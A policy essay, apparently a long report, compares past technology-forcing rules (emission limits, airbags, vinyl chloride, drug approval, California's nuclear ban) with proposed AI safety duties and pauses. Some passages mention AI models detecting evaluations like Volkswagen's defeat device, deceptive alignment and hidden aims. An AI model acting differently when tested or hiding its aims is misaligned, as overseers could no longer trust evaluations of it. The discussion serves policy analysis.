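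His evidence was thin. Companies had supplied data on 500 test vehicles, of which only one had met the limits, and no car had been driven the full 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore relied on a forecast:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

One Chrysler emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA multiplied this by 0.67 to get 0.18 grams, less than half the limit. That factor implied that the car would get cleaner with age, partly because the agency assumed that the owner would replace the converter once. The National Academy had used a factor of 2.5, which would have put the same car over the limit at 0.68 grams. General Motors had hardly tested the best kind of converter, so the EPA combined exhaust data from a General Motors engine with performance data from converters tested mainly on Fords.

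The D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof between the carmakers and the EPA. The carmakers had to show that their cars could not comply, because they had the test data, and the court found that they had shown this on the balance of probabilities. The EPA then had to show that its forecasting method was reliable, because the method was its own, and the court found that it had not.

The judges chose this arrangement after comparing two possible mistakes: wrongly refusing to delay the limits, and delaying them needlessly. An EPA official had argued that a wrong refusal was safer, since the agency could relax the limits later but nobody could undo a needless delay. The judges disagreed because Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors in cutting emissions, and relaxing the limits at the last minute would leave Ford with cleaner cars that drove worse than its rivals'. About one American job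 in seven depended on car production, and the judges did not believe the government would ever shut the industry down.

A needless delay, on the other hand, would do little harm. Cars built for 1974 already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. If the 1975 models were expensive and unpleasant to drive, people might even keep their older, dirtier cars longer. The court concluded that wrongly refusing a delay was the greater risk.

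The same reasoning could lead to the opposite result for AI. If wrongly releasing a model might cause a catastrophe, and wrongly holding it back would mean losing some months of its benefits, the developer should bear most of the burden. This is close to Akash's argument for the duty. The court's reasoning would favour releasing a model whose worst plausible harm was modest and easy to reverse.

However, giving AI developers the same exemption as carmakers would be a mistake unless it came with demanding conditions. Carmakers had to work to prove that the technology for meeting the emission limits was unavailable. Supporters of a duty to demonstrate AI safety already concede that nobody knows how to do so, so every developer could quote them and qualify for an exemption on the first day.

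### What the delay achieved

The court sent the case back, and in April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay, although the technology looked much better by then. According to the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), three of six General Motors test cars had met the limits after 50,000 miles and two more had nearly done so. The EPA had also replaced its old forecast with a statistical simulation. The agency was 95% confident that General Motors could meet the limits with at least 93% of its sales and Ford with 55%, but it did not have that confidence in any Chrysler. The industry-wide figure was 66%, which Ruckelshaus thought too low to satisfy demand.

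He worried even more about production. The industry would need about ten million converters in a year and had no significant experience mass-producing them. He might have discounted this warning from the carmakers, but two companies that made converter parts also gave it, even though a delay would cost them sales.

Ruckelshaus attached conditions to the delay. Cars sold in most of the country could emit only about half as much as the 1974 limits allowed, a limit most models could meet without a converter. In California, which had about 10% of national sales, he set limits strict enough to require converters on essentially every new car. Each company would have to learn to make them, but on a scale small enough that a production problem would not stop the whole industry.

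Dexter reports that General Motors fitted converters to all its 1975 cars, Chrysler to 75% and Ford to 70%, at a cost to the buyer of about $110. General Motors, which had spent heavily on converters, now defended them in Congress against Ford and Chrysler, which both wanted the 1974 limits frozen.

Congress postponed the original limits again in 1974, and the EPA postponed them in 1975. In 1977 Congress delayed them into the 1980s and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1 gram. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* summed up the results to that point as missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement hampered by court disputes.

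Yet a car could meet the original limits by 1976. That June, California officials announced that four Volvos had averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, after allowing for 50,000 miles of wear. They also used less fuel than dirtier Volvos sold elsewhere. The cars had a three-way converter, which removes all three pollutants but works only if the engine burns air and fuel in a ratio very close to 14.5 to 1. An oxygen sensor and a small computer kept the ratio there. Early in 1975, a General Motors vice president had called this technology "a theoretical possibility". By 2004 the nitrogen oxide limit was 0.07 grams, a cut of about 98% in 30 years by Johnson's calculation.

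Much of the progress came from companies other than the American carmakers. Engelhard, a catalyst supplier, announced in 1972 that a converter had lasted 50,000 miles, though Ford objected that the test had used special petrol and the wrong driving cycle. Engelhard officials said Chrysler then dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for contradicting Chrysler in public. Chrysler denied this. By December 1972, Honda had an engine that met the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a converter.

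These outsiders let regulators check carmakers' claims about what was impossible. AI regulators would have fewer of them. An independent company can buy a car and fit a converter to it, but it needs the developer's permission to retrain a closed frontier model or examine its internals. Hearings can fill part of the gap. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies how the EPA's assessments and hearings of 1972 to 1975 produced knowledge for both regulators and companies.

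### The dummy's neck

While the EPA was arguing about exhaust, the Department of Transportation was trying to force carmakers to develop airbags. Only 20% to 30% of people in cars wore lap belts, and 1% to 5% wore both lap and shoulder belts. The department's road safety agency therefore ordered carmakers to equip every seat by August 1975 with protection that worked without any action by the occupant. In one test, a car would hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour with instrumented dummies inside. A dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 times the acceleration of gravity, except for very brief peaks, and the load on its upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds.

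The carmakers argued that the agency could require only devices that were ready to install. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected this in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), because under that reading the agency could never require an improvement that carmakers had not already chosen to make. The agency could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, but it could make companies spend more on safety technology than they wanted to.

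The carmakers won their challenge to the dummy. The law required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", which the court took to mean that identical tests must give identical results, measured by instruments and not left to opinion. The dummy's specification did not ensure this, because it allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and it left similar latitude in the chest and the head itself. The same car could pass with one approved dummy and fail with another. The engineering committee responsible for the specification had said that it should serve only as a guide.

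The agency promised a better dummy specification later. Until then, it would not penalise a carmaker whose own tests showed compliance if the agency got a different result because of the dummies. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance illusory, because officials would still have to judge what had caused the difference. It held that the agency could make companies invent a safety device, but not the device for measuring it as well. The court delayed the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a proper dummy.

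Judge Miller disagreed with this part of the ruling. He thought the law required measurable injury limits but not a finished test on the day the agency announced them. He argued that testing methods improve as the technology does, and that the industry could help develop both. He feared that the majority had indefinitely postponed a device that would save lives.

Later events gave both sides some support. The agency issued a much fuller dummy specification in 1973, so the majority had asked for something achievable. But the airbag rule "foundered both in the courts and in Congress", according to the decision in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), and Congress did not pass a law requiring airbags in all new cars until 1991.

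Carmakers could track their progress toward exhaust limits because instruments could already measure what came out of a car. If a car with a converter emitted 0.6 grams when the limit was 0.41, engineers knew how far they had to go and could tell whether the next version was better. Without a good measure, a company can spend a great deal on research and not know whether it is making progress.

AI developers often lack a way to measure whether a model is safe, as well as the technology to make it safe. A model's score can depend on its scaffold, the software built around it, just as the forces measured on a crash dummy's head depended on its neck. A regulator could remove much of this variation by specifying the scaffold, the prompts and the time allowed, as the car safety agency did with the dummy's design.

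That would make the test repeatable, but it might still measure the wrong thing. The carmakers had also argued that the dummy predicted human injuries poorly, and the court did not need to decide whether they were right. For AI, measuring the right thing is harder than making the test repeatable. A model could get the same score every time on a standard honesty test and behave quite differently when given real work.

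Even a good measuring instrument can give misleading results if the product can detect the test. Johnson describes how Volkswagen's software overrode its diesel cars' nitrogen oxide controls except under the precise conditions of the official test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could have a similar effect even if no developer intended it. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure a model's aims.

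### Vinyl chloride and the electric car

Factories use vinyl chloride, a gas, to make the plastic PVC. In January 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) learned that cancers among workers at a B.F. Goodrich plant might be linked to their jobs. The exposure limit was then 500 parts per million of air. In May, OSHA proposed "no detectable level", as measured by a specified method, in its *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride*. The final limit was 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours. According to research by NIOSH, the government's institute for occupational safety, this limit required state-of-the-art controls.

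The industry went to court and lost. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, the judges emphasised the danger to the 6,500 workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether companies could comply. They gave feasibility much less attention than the court did in the exhaust case, where the harm of delay was a slight increase in smog rather than cancer.

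The standard seems to have worked, and at a lower cost than its opponents feared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *OSHA's 1974 vinyl chloride standard* compared official forecasts of feasibility and cost with what happened afterwards. The Cry Wolf Project (1995), which campaigns against exaggerated claims about the cost of regulation, says the office's work shows that the rule was "far, far cheaper" than opponents predicted. Opponents have a reason to predict high costs, so beating their forecast is a modest achievement. But in a wider study, the office found that OSHA's own analyses were also poor assessments of what leading-edge technology could do.

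California's electric-car mandate was less successful. In 1990 the state's Air Resources Board required 2% of the cars that large manufacturers sold there in 1998 to produce no emissions, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Anyone could check whether a company had complied, but batteries were heavy and expensive and gave the cars a short range. In 1996 the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and it later let companies meet much of the remaining requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. The deadline encouraged research, but the research did not produce a good enough battery in time.

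### What made forcing work

| Rule | Measure | State of the technology | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits, 1970 | Grams per mile | Converters under study since the 1950s | Delay, with stricter interim limits |
| Airbags, for 1975 | Forces on an inconsistent dummy | In late development | Later dates set by the agency |
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | Parts per million of air | State-of-the-art plant controls | Respirators where controls fell short |
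| Electric cars, 1990 | Share of sales | Batteries too heavy and costly | Quotas dropped or loosened |

The exhaust and vinyl chloride rules had a target that officials could measure and a technical route that engineers already understood. The airbag rule had no adequate measure, and no battery was good enough to meet the electric-car rule. Four cases cannot establish a general law, but rules that force new technology seem to work best at the last stage of development, when engineers have a promising device and companies have little reason of their own to finish it.

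Some AI safeguards are at that stage. Developers already use filters, account checks and monitoring to prevent misuse, and they can measure how long a red team takes to get past them. Requiring developers to improve these safeguards would resemble the exhaust limits. Finding out whether a model has dangerous hidden aims is more like developing the electric-car battery, but harder, because nobody has a reliable way to recognise success.

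For a forcing rule to work, companies must also believe the deadline will be enforced. The D.C. Circuit noticed that the threat to close the car industry was not believable, because without approved 1975 models the factories would have had nothing to build. A regulator could more easily refuse to approve a new AI model, because the developer's existing models would stay on sale. Pressure to keep up with foreign developers would still weaken the threat.

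Car production continued under the exhaust limits partly because Congress gave the industry more than three years' notice. An affirmative safety duty that applied to the next frontier model would give its developer a few months at most. If the duty covered a harm that nobody could yet rule out, it would act as a moratorium until the research succeeded. A duty that began in three years would leave time for research, but developers could keep releasing models in the meantime without showing that they were safe. Anyone who defends the duty as a way to drive research has to decide whether to accept that risk.

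Relief from the rule is also more dangerous for AI than it was for cars. When the EPA postponed the exhaust limits, people breathed slightly dirtier air for another year. Relief from an AI rule would let a developer release a model it had failed to show was safe. Ruckelshaus's treatment of California suggests a compromise: developers that miss the standard could supply only a small group of vetted users. This would limit misuse but do little about a model that could cause harm inside the company that built it.

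### Whether rewards should come first

A duty could change how much developers spend on safety by making their revenue depend on it. If each month's delay cost a company $400 million in profit, it would be worth paying up to $1.2 billion for research that brought approval forward by three months. Few voluntary commitments create an incentive of that size. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but later left the team with only 1% to 2%.

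However, the company would buy whatever research satisfied the regulator at the lowest cost. That research would make models safer if the test were good, but if the test were poor, the company might instead spend the money on learning to pass it or on lawyers to challenge it.

Arbel, a law professor, thinks governments should begin with rewards instead, because strict rules on AI have little political support in the United States and nobody yet knows what to require. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars, and Arbel writes that "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI". Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise as models become more capable, so a law based on them might reward ordinary gains in capability.

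The rewards Arbel proposes include tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and a presidential medal. Arbel models the credits on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used a tax credit to encourage drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Customers could also get a tax reduction, perhaps 10%, for using AI systems that had passed safety certification.

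The converter's history supports Arbel's view that a mandate works better once somebody has a device to mandate. It gives less support to relying on rewards after that point. Carmakers knew in 1957 that converters were promising, but did not put them on most cars until the 1975 models. A federal official told Congress in 1967 that emission technology had "tended to meander along" until regulation pushed it forward. The three-way converter also shows that a strict limit can take engineers somewhat beyond what established companies consider practical.

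Some of Arbel's rewards, like a mandate, would require a safety test that doesn't yet exist. The certification would cover resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and no current test can reliably show that a model has this resistance. A research credit avoids this problem because a company can earn it without proving that its model is safe. Auditors would still have to distinguish safety research from work that mainly makes models more capable. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to the credits, but thinks companies would gain too little from cheating to try it.

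Governments could also pay for the tests. The Sixth Circuit expected the road safety agency to provide the dummy before enforcing the airbag rule. An AI regulator could likewise provide the tests, if developers were required to give it access to their models. It could then impose the duty for one harm at a time, once the test for that harm was consistent enough to enforce and accurate enough to be useful.

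## Drug approval before modern clinical trials

Congress began regulating medicines before there was a good way to test them. It required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938 and that they worked in 1962, but officials did not define an adequate study until 1970. Companies kept selling new drugs throughout this period. Requiring proof therefore need not halt an industry that has no agreed way of providing it, although much of what companies submitted in those years proved very little.

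### A poisonous medicine

A 1906 US law let federal officials seize a mislabelled drug but did not let them make a company test one. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, Junod's short history of the US Food and Drug Administration's work, describes the case of Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy that some patients took instead of insulin. When the FDA charged its maker with fraud in the 1930s, he produced letters of thanks from customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still ruled for the maker because he had not meant to deceive anyone, and Banbar stayed on sale.

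In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poison related to antifreeze and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had not tested it on animals or people, and 105 patients died, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The FDA could act against the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress had been stuck for some time on a law to replace the one from 1906, and Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the deaths hastened the new law's passage.

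The 1938 Act required a company to submit "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether a drug was safe when used as directed on its label. It did not specify the methods or require animal tests. The FDA had 60 days to review an application and could extend this to 180. It could refuse the drug or ask for more data, but a company that had heard nothing after 60 days could start selling.

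A company could always meet this duty by running whatever tests existed. An AI law with the same wording would be just as feasible to follow, since developers would only have to run the best evaluations available, even if the results justified little confidence.

### The controlled trial

Good tests of drugs on people were rare in 1938. Until the mid-1930s, American courts had tended to treat experiments on patients as malpractice. FDA scientists published an outline of sound trial design in the 1940s, but it carried a disclaimer that it was "not a regulation".

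They had in mind a controlled trial, which compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not. Without the second group, nobody can tell whether patients got better because of the drug or would have recovered anyway. The comparison also fails if doctors give the drug to their healthier patients. In the late 1940s the British statistician A. Bradford Hill and his colleagues avoided this problem by assigning tuberculosis patients to streptomycin, a new antibiotic, at random. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everybody, which made it easier to justify leaving some patients without it. American researchers, who had ample supplies, got less conclusive results.

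This method arose from a shortage of medicine in another country, not from the American duty to prove safety, and that duty did little to spread it. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials still had no control group. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer, later recalled that applications amounted to testimonials. A company would give samples to a doctor, who would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients "and they all got along fine".

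Officials allowed most of these drugs onto the market. About 7,000 formulations went on sale under applications approved between 1938 and 1962, or nearly 300 a year. A federal judge, Latchum (1970), took these figures from a later review for his opinion in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*.

The 1938 law helped prevent one disaster. In 1961 researchers discovered that thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects. The FDA had not approved it because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had doubts about the drug. The duty the law imposed was vague, but it was enough when an official was prepared to withhold approval. However, the company had already sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without explaining that the drug was experimental. According to Junod, more than a dozen affected babies were born in the United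 States.

### What Congress asked for in 1962

After years of argument over a new drug law, the thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass the 1962 amendments almost at once. The amendments required a company to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug had the effect it claimed. They also required the FDA to approve each drug explicitly, so a company could no longer start selling a drug just because a deadline had passed.

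"Substantial evidence" was a low standard of proof. A former FDA chief counsel placed it between a scintilla and a preponderance, so evidence could meet it without showing that a claim was more likely true than false. The Senate committee expected experts to disagree about many drugs and did not want disagreement alone to keep a drug off the market.

The 1962 law was much stricter about the kind of evidence than about the degree of certainty. The evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which those experts could fairly conclude that the drug worked. Companies agreed to this phrase in a last-minute compromise, apparently without realizing how much they would have to do to meet it. Proposals for AI usually focus on how certain a developer must be. Regulators could instead follow the 1962 law and accept moderate confidence, but require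 that it come from a properly designed experiment.

Congress did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled", and for several years companies had to work out what the terms meant from the FDA's letters of refusal. FDA staff were reluctant to help design trials because they feared they could not then judge the results neutrally. The agency later decided that this caution wasted resources and delayed useful drugs, and it became closely involved in trial design.

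### Reviewing what was already on sale

The new duty also covered drugs that the FDA had approved on safety alone since 1938. The agency was fully occupied with new applications, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the older drugs. Thirty panels of six experts spent two years evaluating some 4,000 formulations from 237 companies. They rated about 7% ineffective and a considerable number effective. Most received ratings in between, such as "possibly effective".

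Even the worst drugs were hard to remove. Panalba, a combination of antibiotics, was one of the drug company Upjohn's best-selling products. Mintz (1969) reported in *Science* that the reviewers had called it hazardous, and that Upjohn sued when the FDA tried to take it off the market. A court stopped the FDA from acting until it had ruled on the company's objections.

The FDA faced the prospect of a formal hearing for every drug it wanted to withdraw. In September 1969 it issued a regulation that finally defined an adequate and well-controlled study, and it refused a hearing to any company that had no such study to present. A court struck the regulation down because the FDA had not asked for comments first. The agency did so and issued a similar version in May 1970. A study had to:

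1. state its objective clearly;
2. choose suitable patients and divide them into comparable groups in a way that limited bias;
3. explain how the researchers observed and recorded results, and how they limited bias while doing so;
4. compare the drug with a placebo, no treatment, another active treatment or past cases;
5. summarise how the researchers analysed the data.

The drug industry's association accepted these principles for new drugs but wanted a lower standard for old ones. It also argued that there were too few clinical investigators to test everything already on sale. The FDA responded by setting fixed periods for completing the studies, which it could extend for medical reasons.

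Latchum upheld the regulation in October 1970. He thought the five criteria were the minimum for any objective study and that they left researchers plenty of choice, though he warned that a study could meet them all and still be invalid. The Sixth Circuit had already approved very similar criteria in Upjohn's case, two years before it rejected the road safety agency's crash dummy. Unlike the car safety law, the drug law required only sound studies and left experts to judge them. That approach would suit AI evaluations better because few of them are as repeatable as a crash test.

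The Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (Douglas, 1973) that experts' general agreement that a drug works counts only if it rests on substantial evidence.

### What stayed on sale, and what slowed down

The review eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and combinations, far more than the panels had rated ineffective outright. Manufacturers presumably failed to produce better evidence for many of the drugs with middling ratings, and the review also covered copies that had entered the market without approval. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief". By the end of 1971, the agency had turned down dozens of requests for hearings and granted none.

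Companies could keep selling these drugs until the FDA acted, and some still do. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency decided one case, on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen hormones, in May 2026, almost 64 years after the law passed. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines, and the drugs involved may stay on the market until their cases close.

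Companies also kept seeking approval for new drugs, and the FDA was receiving between 100 and 200 applications in 1966. But companies introduced fewer new drugs after 1962, and by the mid-1970s critics complained of a "drug lag". *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), from a website critical of the agency, cites research by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found little sign in 1973 that the 1962 law had reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs reaching the market. If so, patients lost useful drugs along with useless ones. The loss was probably worst for people with rare diseases, because a trial costs about as much for a drug with few buyers as for one with many.

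Peltzman's and Temple's findings conflict less than they seem to, because a drug can work even if the studies of it are dreadful. The law's clearest achievement was to improve what doctors and regulators knew. By the late 1970s, companies routinely stated in advance what a trial would measure and how they would analyse it.

This history counts against the third step of the feasibility objection, that an activity must stop if nobody can provide the proof the law requires. The duty did not act as a moratorium because officials did not enforce it as one. They accepted weak evidence for 24 years, then took nearly eight more to define good evidence. The history only partly supports the hope that a duty will drive research, because the controlled trial, like the catalytic converter, already existed when Congress made it necessary. AI researchers already have such a method for measuring a model's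 help with biological weapons, but not for finding its hidden aims.

### Calls for an FDA for AI

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, proposed an approval system modelled on the FDA in October 2026. The aim is to move the burden of proof to the developer. Hinton said that a drug company does about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and thought AI companies should face at least the same demand, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), stresses that Hinton does not want AI to stop and doubts that it could.

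*Certified Safe* (2024) also calls for serious consideration of approval regulation, but lists several preparations governments should make before applying it to frontier models. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices show that approval can work for AI with a stated medical purpose, which a frontier model lacks.

The idea briefly had support in the White House. In May 2026 the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Tech Policy Press argues that the comparison failed because the draft order that followed was voluntary for developers, and President Trump cancelled it an hour before he was due to sign it. The 1938 Act was vague, but it did allow officials to refuse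 a drug.

The Cato Institute (2026) criticizes AI approval on the grounds that nobody knows what made some recent models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Drug companies faced similar uncertainty in 1963, when they had to learn the standard from refusal letters, but they could respond by running a controlled trial. An AI developer might have no equivalent experiment to run.

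The other complaint is that approval delays lead to deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. It cites estimates that delays to this drug and related ones led to thousands of deaths a year. Delaying an AI model could also lead to deaths if the model would have helped doctors or researchers. This is a serious reason to keep reviews short, but it does not bear on whether developers could meet a duty to show that their models are safe.

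### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug companies can test a drug on small groups of people before larger ones. Since 1963 they have needed permission to begin human trials, and this permission is technically an exemption from the ban on unapproved drugs. Early trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, and the final trials before approval involve several hundred to several thousand. By the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Regulators can accept this risk for a drug that treats a serious illness, and they can withdraw the drug if the reaction appears later.

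An AI law could copy the exemption and let developers build and study a model before showing that it is fit for release. But a small drug trial exposes only its participants to the drug, whereas a model under test can reach outsiders, as several of Anthropic's did in 2026. Drugs can harm people other than the patient, as thalidomide harmed children whose mothers took it, but they rarely harm strangers. Congress also responded to thalidomide by requiring researchers to get patients' informed consent, and nobody can get the consent of everyone whom a cyberattack or an epidemic might harm.

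A company also tests a drug for the uses on its label. It can choose patients who have the disease, decide what would count as improvement, and weigh the side effects against that benefit. A general-purpose model has no such label, and a trial of its medical advice would not show whether it helps with software attacks. Carpenter and Ezell give this difficulty of defining the product as one of the main reasons for their doubts, along with deep uncertainty about the harms of frontier AI and the way its risks can spread.

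AI models also change more often than drugs do. A pill approved in 1970 has the same active ingredient today, and its maker has to study it again to make a significant change to its dose or label. AI developers update their models every few months, often before a trial of the old version could finish, and customers connect the models to new tools without asking for approval.

Hinton guesses that the dangers of AI will become much worse in a year or two. If regulators took as long to define adequate evidence as the FDA did after 1962, developers would release many generations of models in the meantime, unless the regulators refused to approve any.

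## California's nuclear waste law and proposals to halt AI until it is shown safe

The requirement to prove that drugs work never halted the American drug industry, because officials accepted weak evidence for years. California imposed a comparable requirement on nuclear power, enforced it as written, and has approved no new nuclear plant since.

In 1976 California's legislature barred the state's Energy Commission from approving a new nuclear plant until the commission found that a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" existed and that the federal government had approved it. High-level waste is mainly spent reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Disposal had to be permanent, so storing the fuel beside the plant did not count. The law required an approved and demonstrated method, but not a working repository. In 1978 the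 commission concluded that no such method existed.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the law

Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law left California no power to impose such a ban. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled for the state without dissent.

The Court agreed with the utilities that only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so a state ban based on safety would have been unlawful. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and whether it was worth the cost. California argued that if nobody solved the disposal problem, waste could build up until reactors had to shut down or costs rose unpredictably. The Court accepted this as an economic reason.

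The utilities also pointed out that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was willing to license plants before a repository existed. The Court replied that the federal decision showed only that it was safe to go ahead with the plants, not that it made economic sense. Although Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, it did not want to do so at all costs.

The ruling is therefore a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. It allowed a state to halt a technology until someone solved an expensive problem, but not to demand proof of safety in a field that Congress had reserved for federal regulators.

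### A condition the builders could not meet

A utility that wanted to build a nuclear plant in California could not satisfy the law through better engineering, because the federal government was responsible for waste disposal. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a permanent repository. Opposition from state officials and residents stopped the project (Nguyen, 2026, *Levin unveils strategy to relocate spent fuel at San Onofre nuclear plant*). In 2015, after the government had abandoned the site, federal safety reviewers reported that the design met nearly all their requirements. They still advised against authorising construction, partly because the government had not secured the necessary land and water rights.

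The San Onofre plant stopped producing electricity in 2012, but more than 1,600 tons of its spent fuel still sit about 100 feet from the Pacific. The plant had no alternative to storing the fuel there, according to the Office of Representative Mike Levin's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (2026).

California's ban is still in force after 50 years, but legislators may end it without waiting for a repository. In August 2026 they passed a bill to commission a study on partly lifting it. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that legislators now worry much less about spent fuel than about meeting the state's goal of getting all its electricity from clean sources by 2045. Wisconsin repealed a similar law in 2016, when the country still had no permanent repository.

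It is hard to tell how many plants the law prevented, because American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, even in states without such a law. But California's case shows that a requirement to demonstrate something first can become a moratorium that outlasts the original worry.

### Europe's halt on new crops

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998 without passing a law to do so. Companies already needed approval to sell such crops, and scientific committees had assessed many of the applications. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food supply.

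The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the case began, and that this had caused undue delay. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. It accepted that regulators might want to be cautious, but thought they could do this by refusing an application or attaching conditions, and could not put off the decision.

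The halt had ended by the time of the ruling. The EU adopted its labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and the European Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn in May 2004. Permission to grow new crops remained much harder to get. The EU next approved a crop for cultivation in 2010, and since 2015 governments have been able to ban cultivation in their own countries without showing that a crop is dangerous.

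Europe's halt lasted less than six years because the governments that imposed it could help write the rules that would end it, whereas California had to wait for a federal decision it did not control.

### What would end a halt on AI

Some supporters of an affirmative safety duty accept that it would stop the development of the most capable AI models, and think it should. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised two public appeals along these lines: the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

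The idea has since reached Congress. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill on 23 September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also temporarily pause other advanced AI, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In December the Future of Life Institute published its own proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*.

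| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, for writing protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| Statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | "Broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in" |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Advanced AI development | A federal regulator is running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models |
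| Sanders and Casar, ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | No condition stated |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Use or deployment of dangerous systems | Independent safety testing, with no condition stated for the most dangerous systems, which the Act bans outright |

The 2023 letter took its very demanding standard, safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", from criminal trials. It said that people should develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, but it did not clearly say what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. The question never arose, because the leading developers kept training larger models.

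Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition would stay in place as long as scientists disagreed. Congress took the opposite approach to drugs in 1962. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on how bad a mistake would be. The statement does not specify which scientists count or how many would have to agree. Its second condition would also allow the public to refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe.

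The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, like Europe's crop moratorium, would end when the government had written rules. Developers would not have to demonstrate anything first. The government could certainly write rules, but the new regulator would then have to decide what developers must show. The bill therefore postpones the feasibility objection without answering it.

Another problem with the bill's ban is that it would cover any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Models already on sale arguably fit that description, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is similarly unsure what proposals to ban AI systems from improving themselves would prohibit without a clear definition.

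The Future of Life Institute's Act relies on outside testers. In 2024, the institute had recommended to Congress that developers have to prove a system suitable for release. If independent testing means only that a tester must look for problems and find none, an inconclusive result would satisfy the Act but not the earlier recommendation.

### Russell's argument

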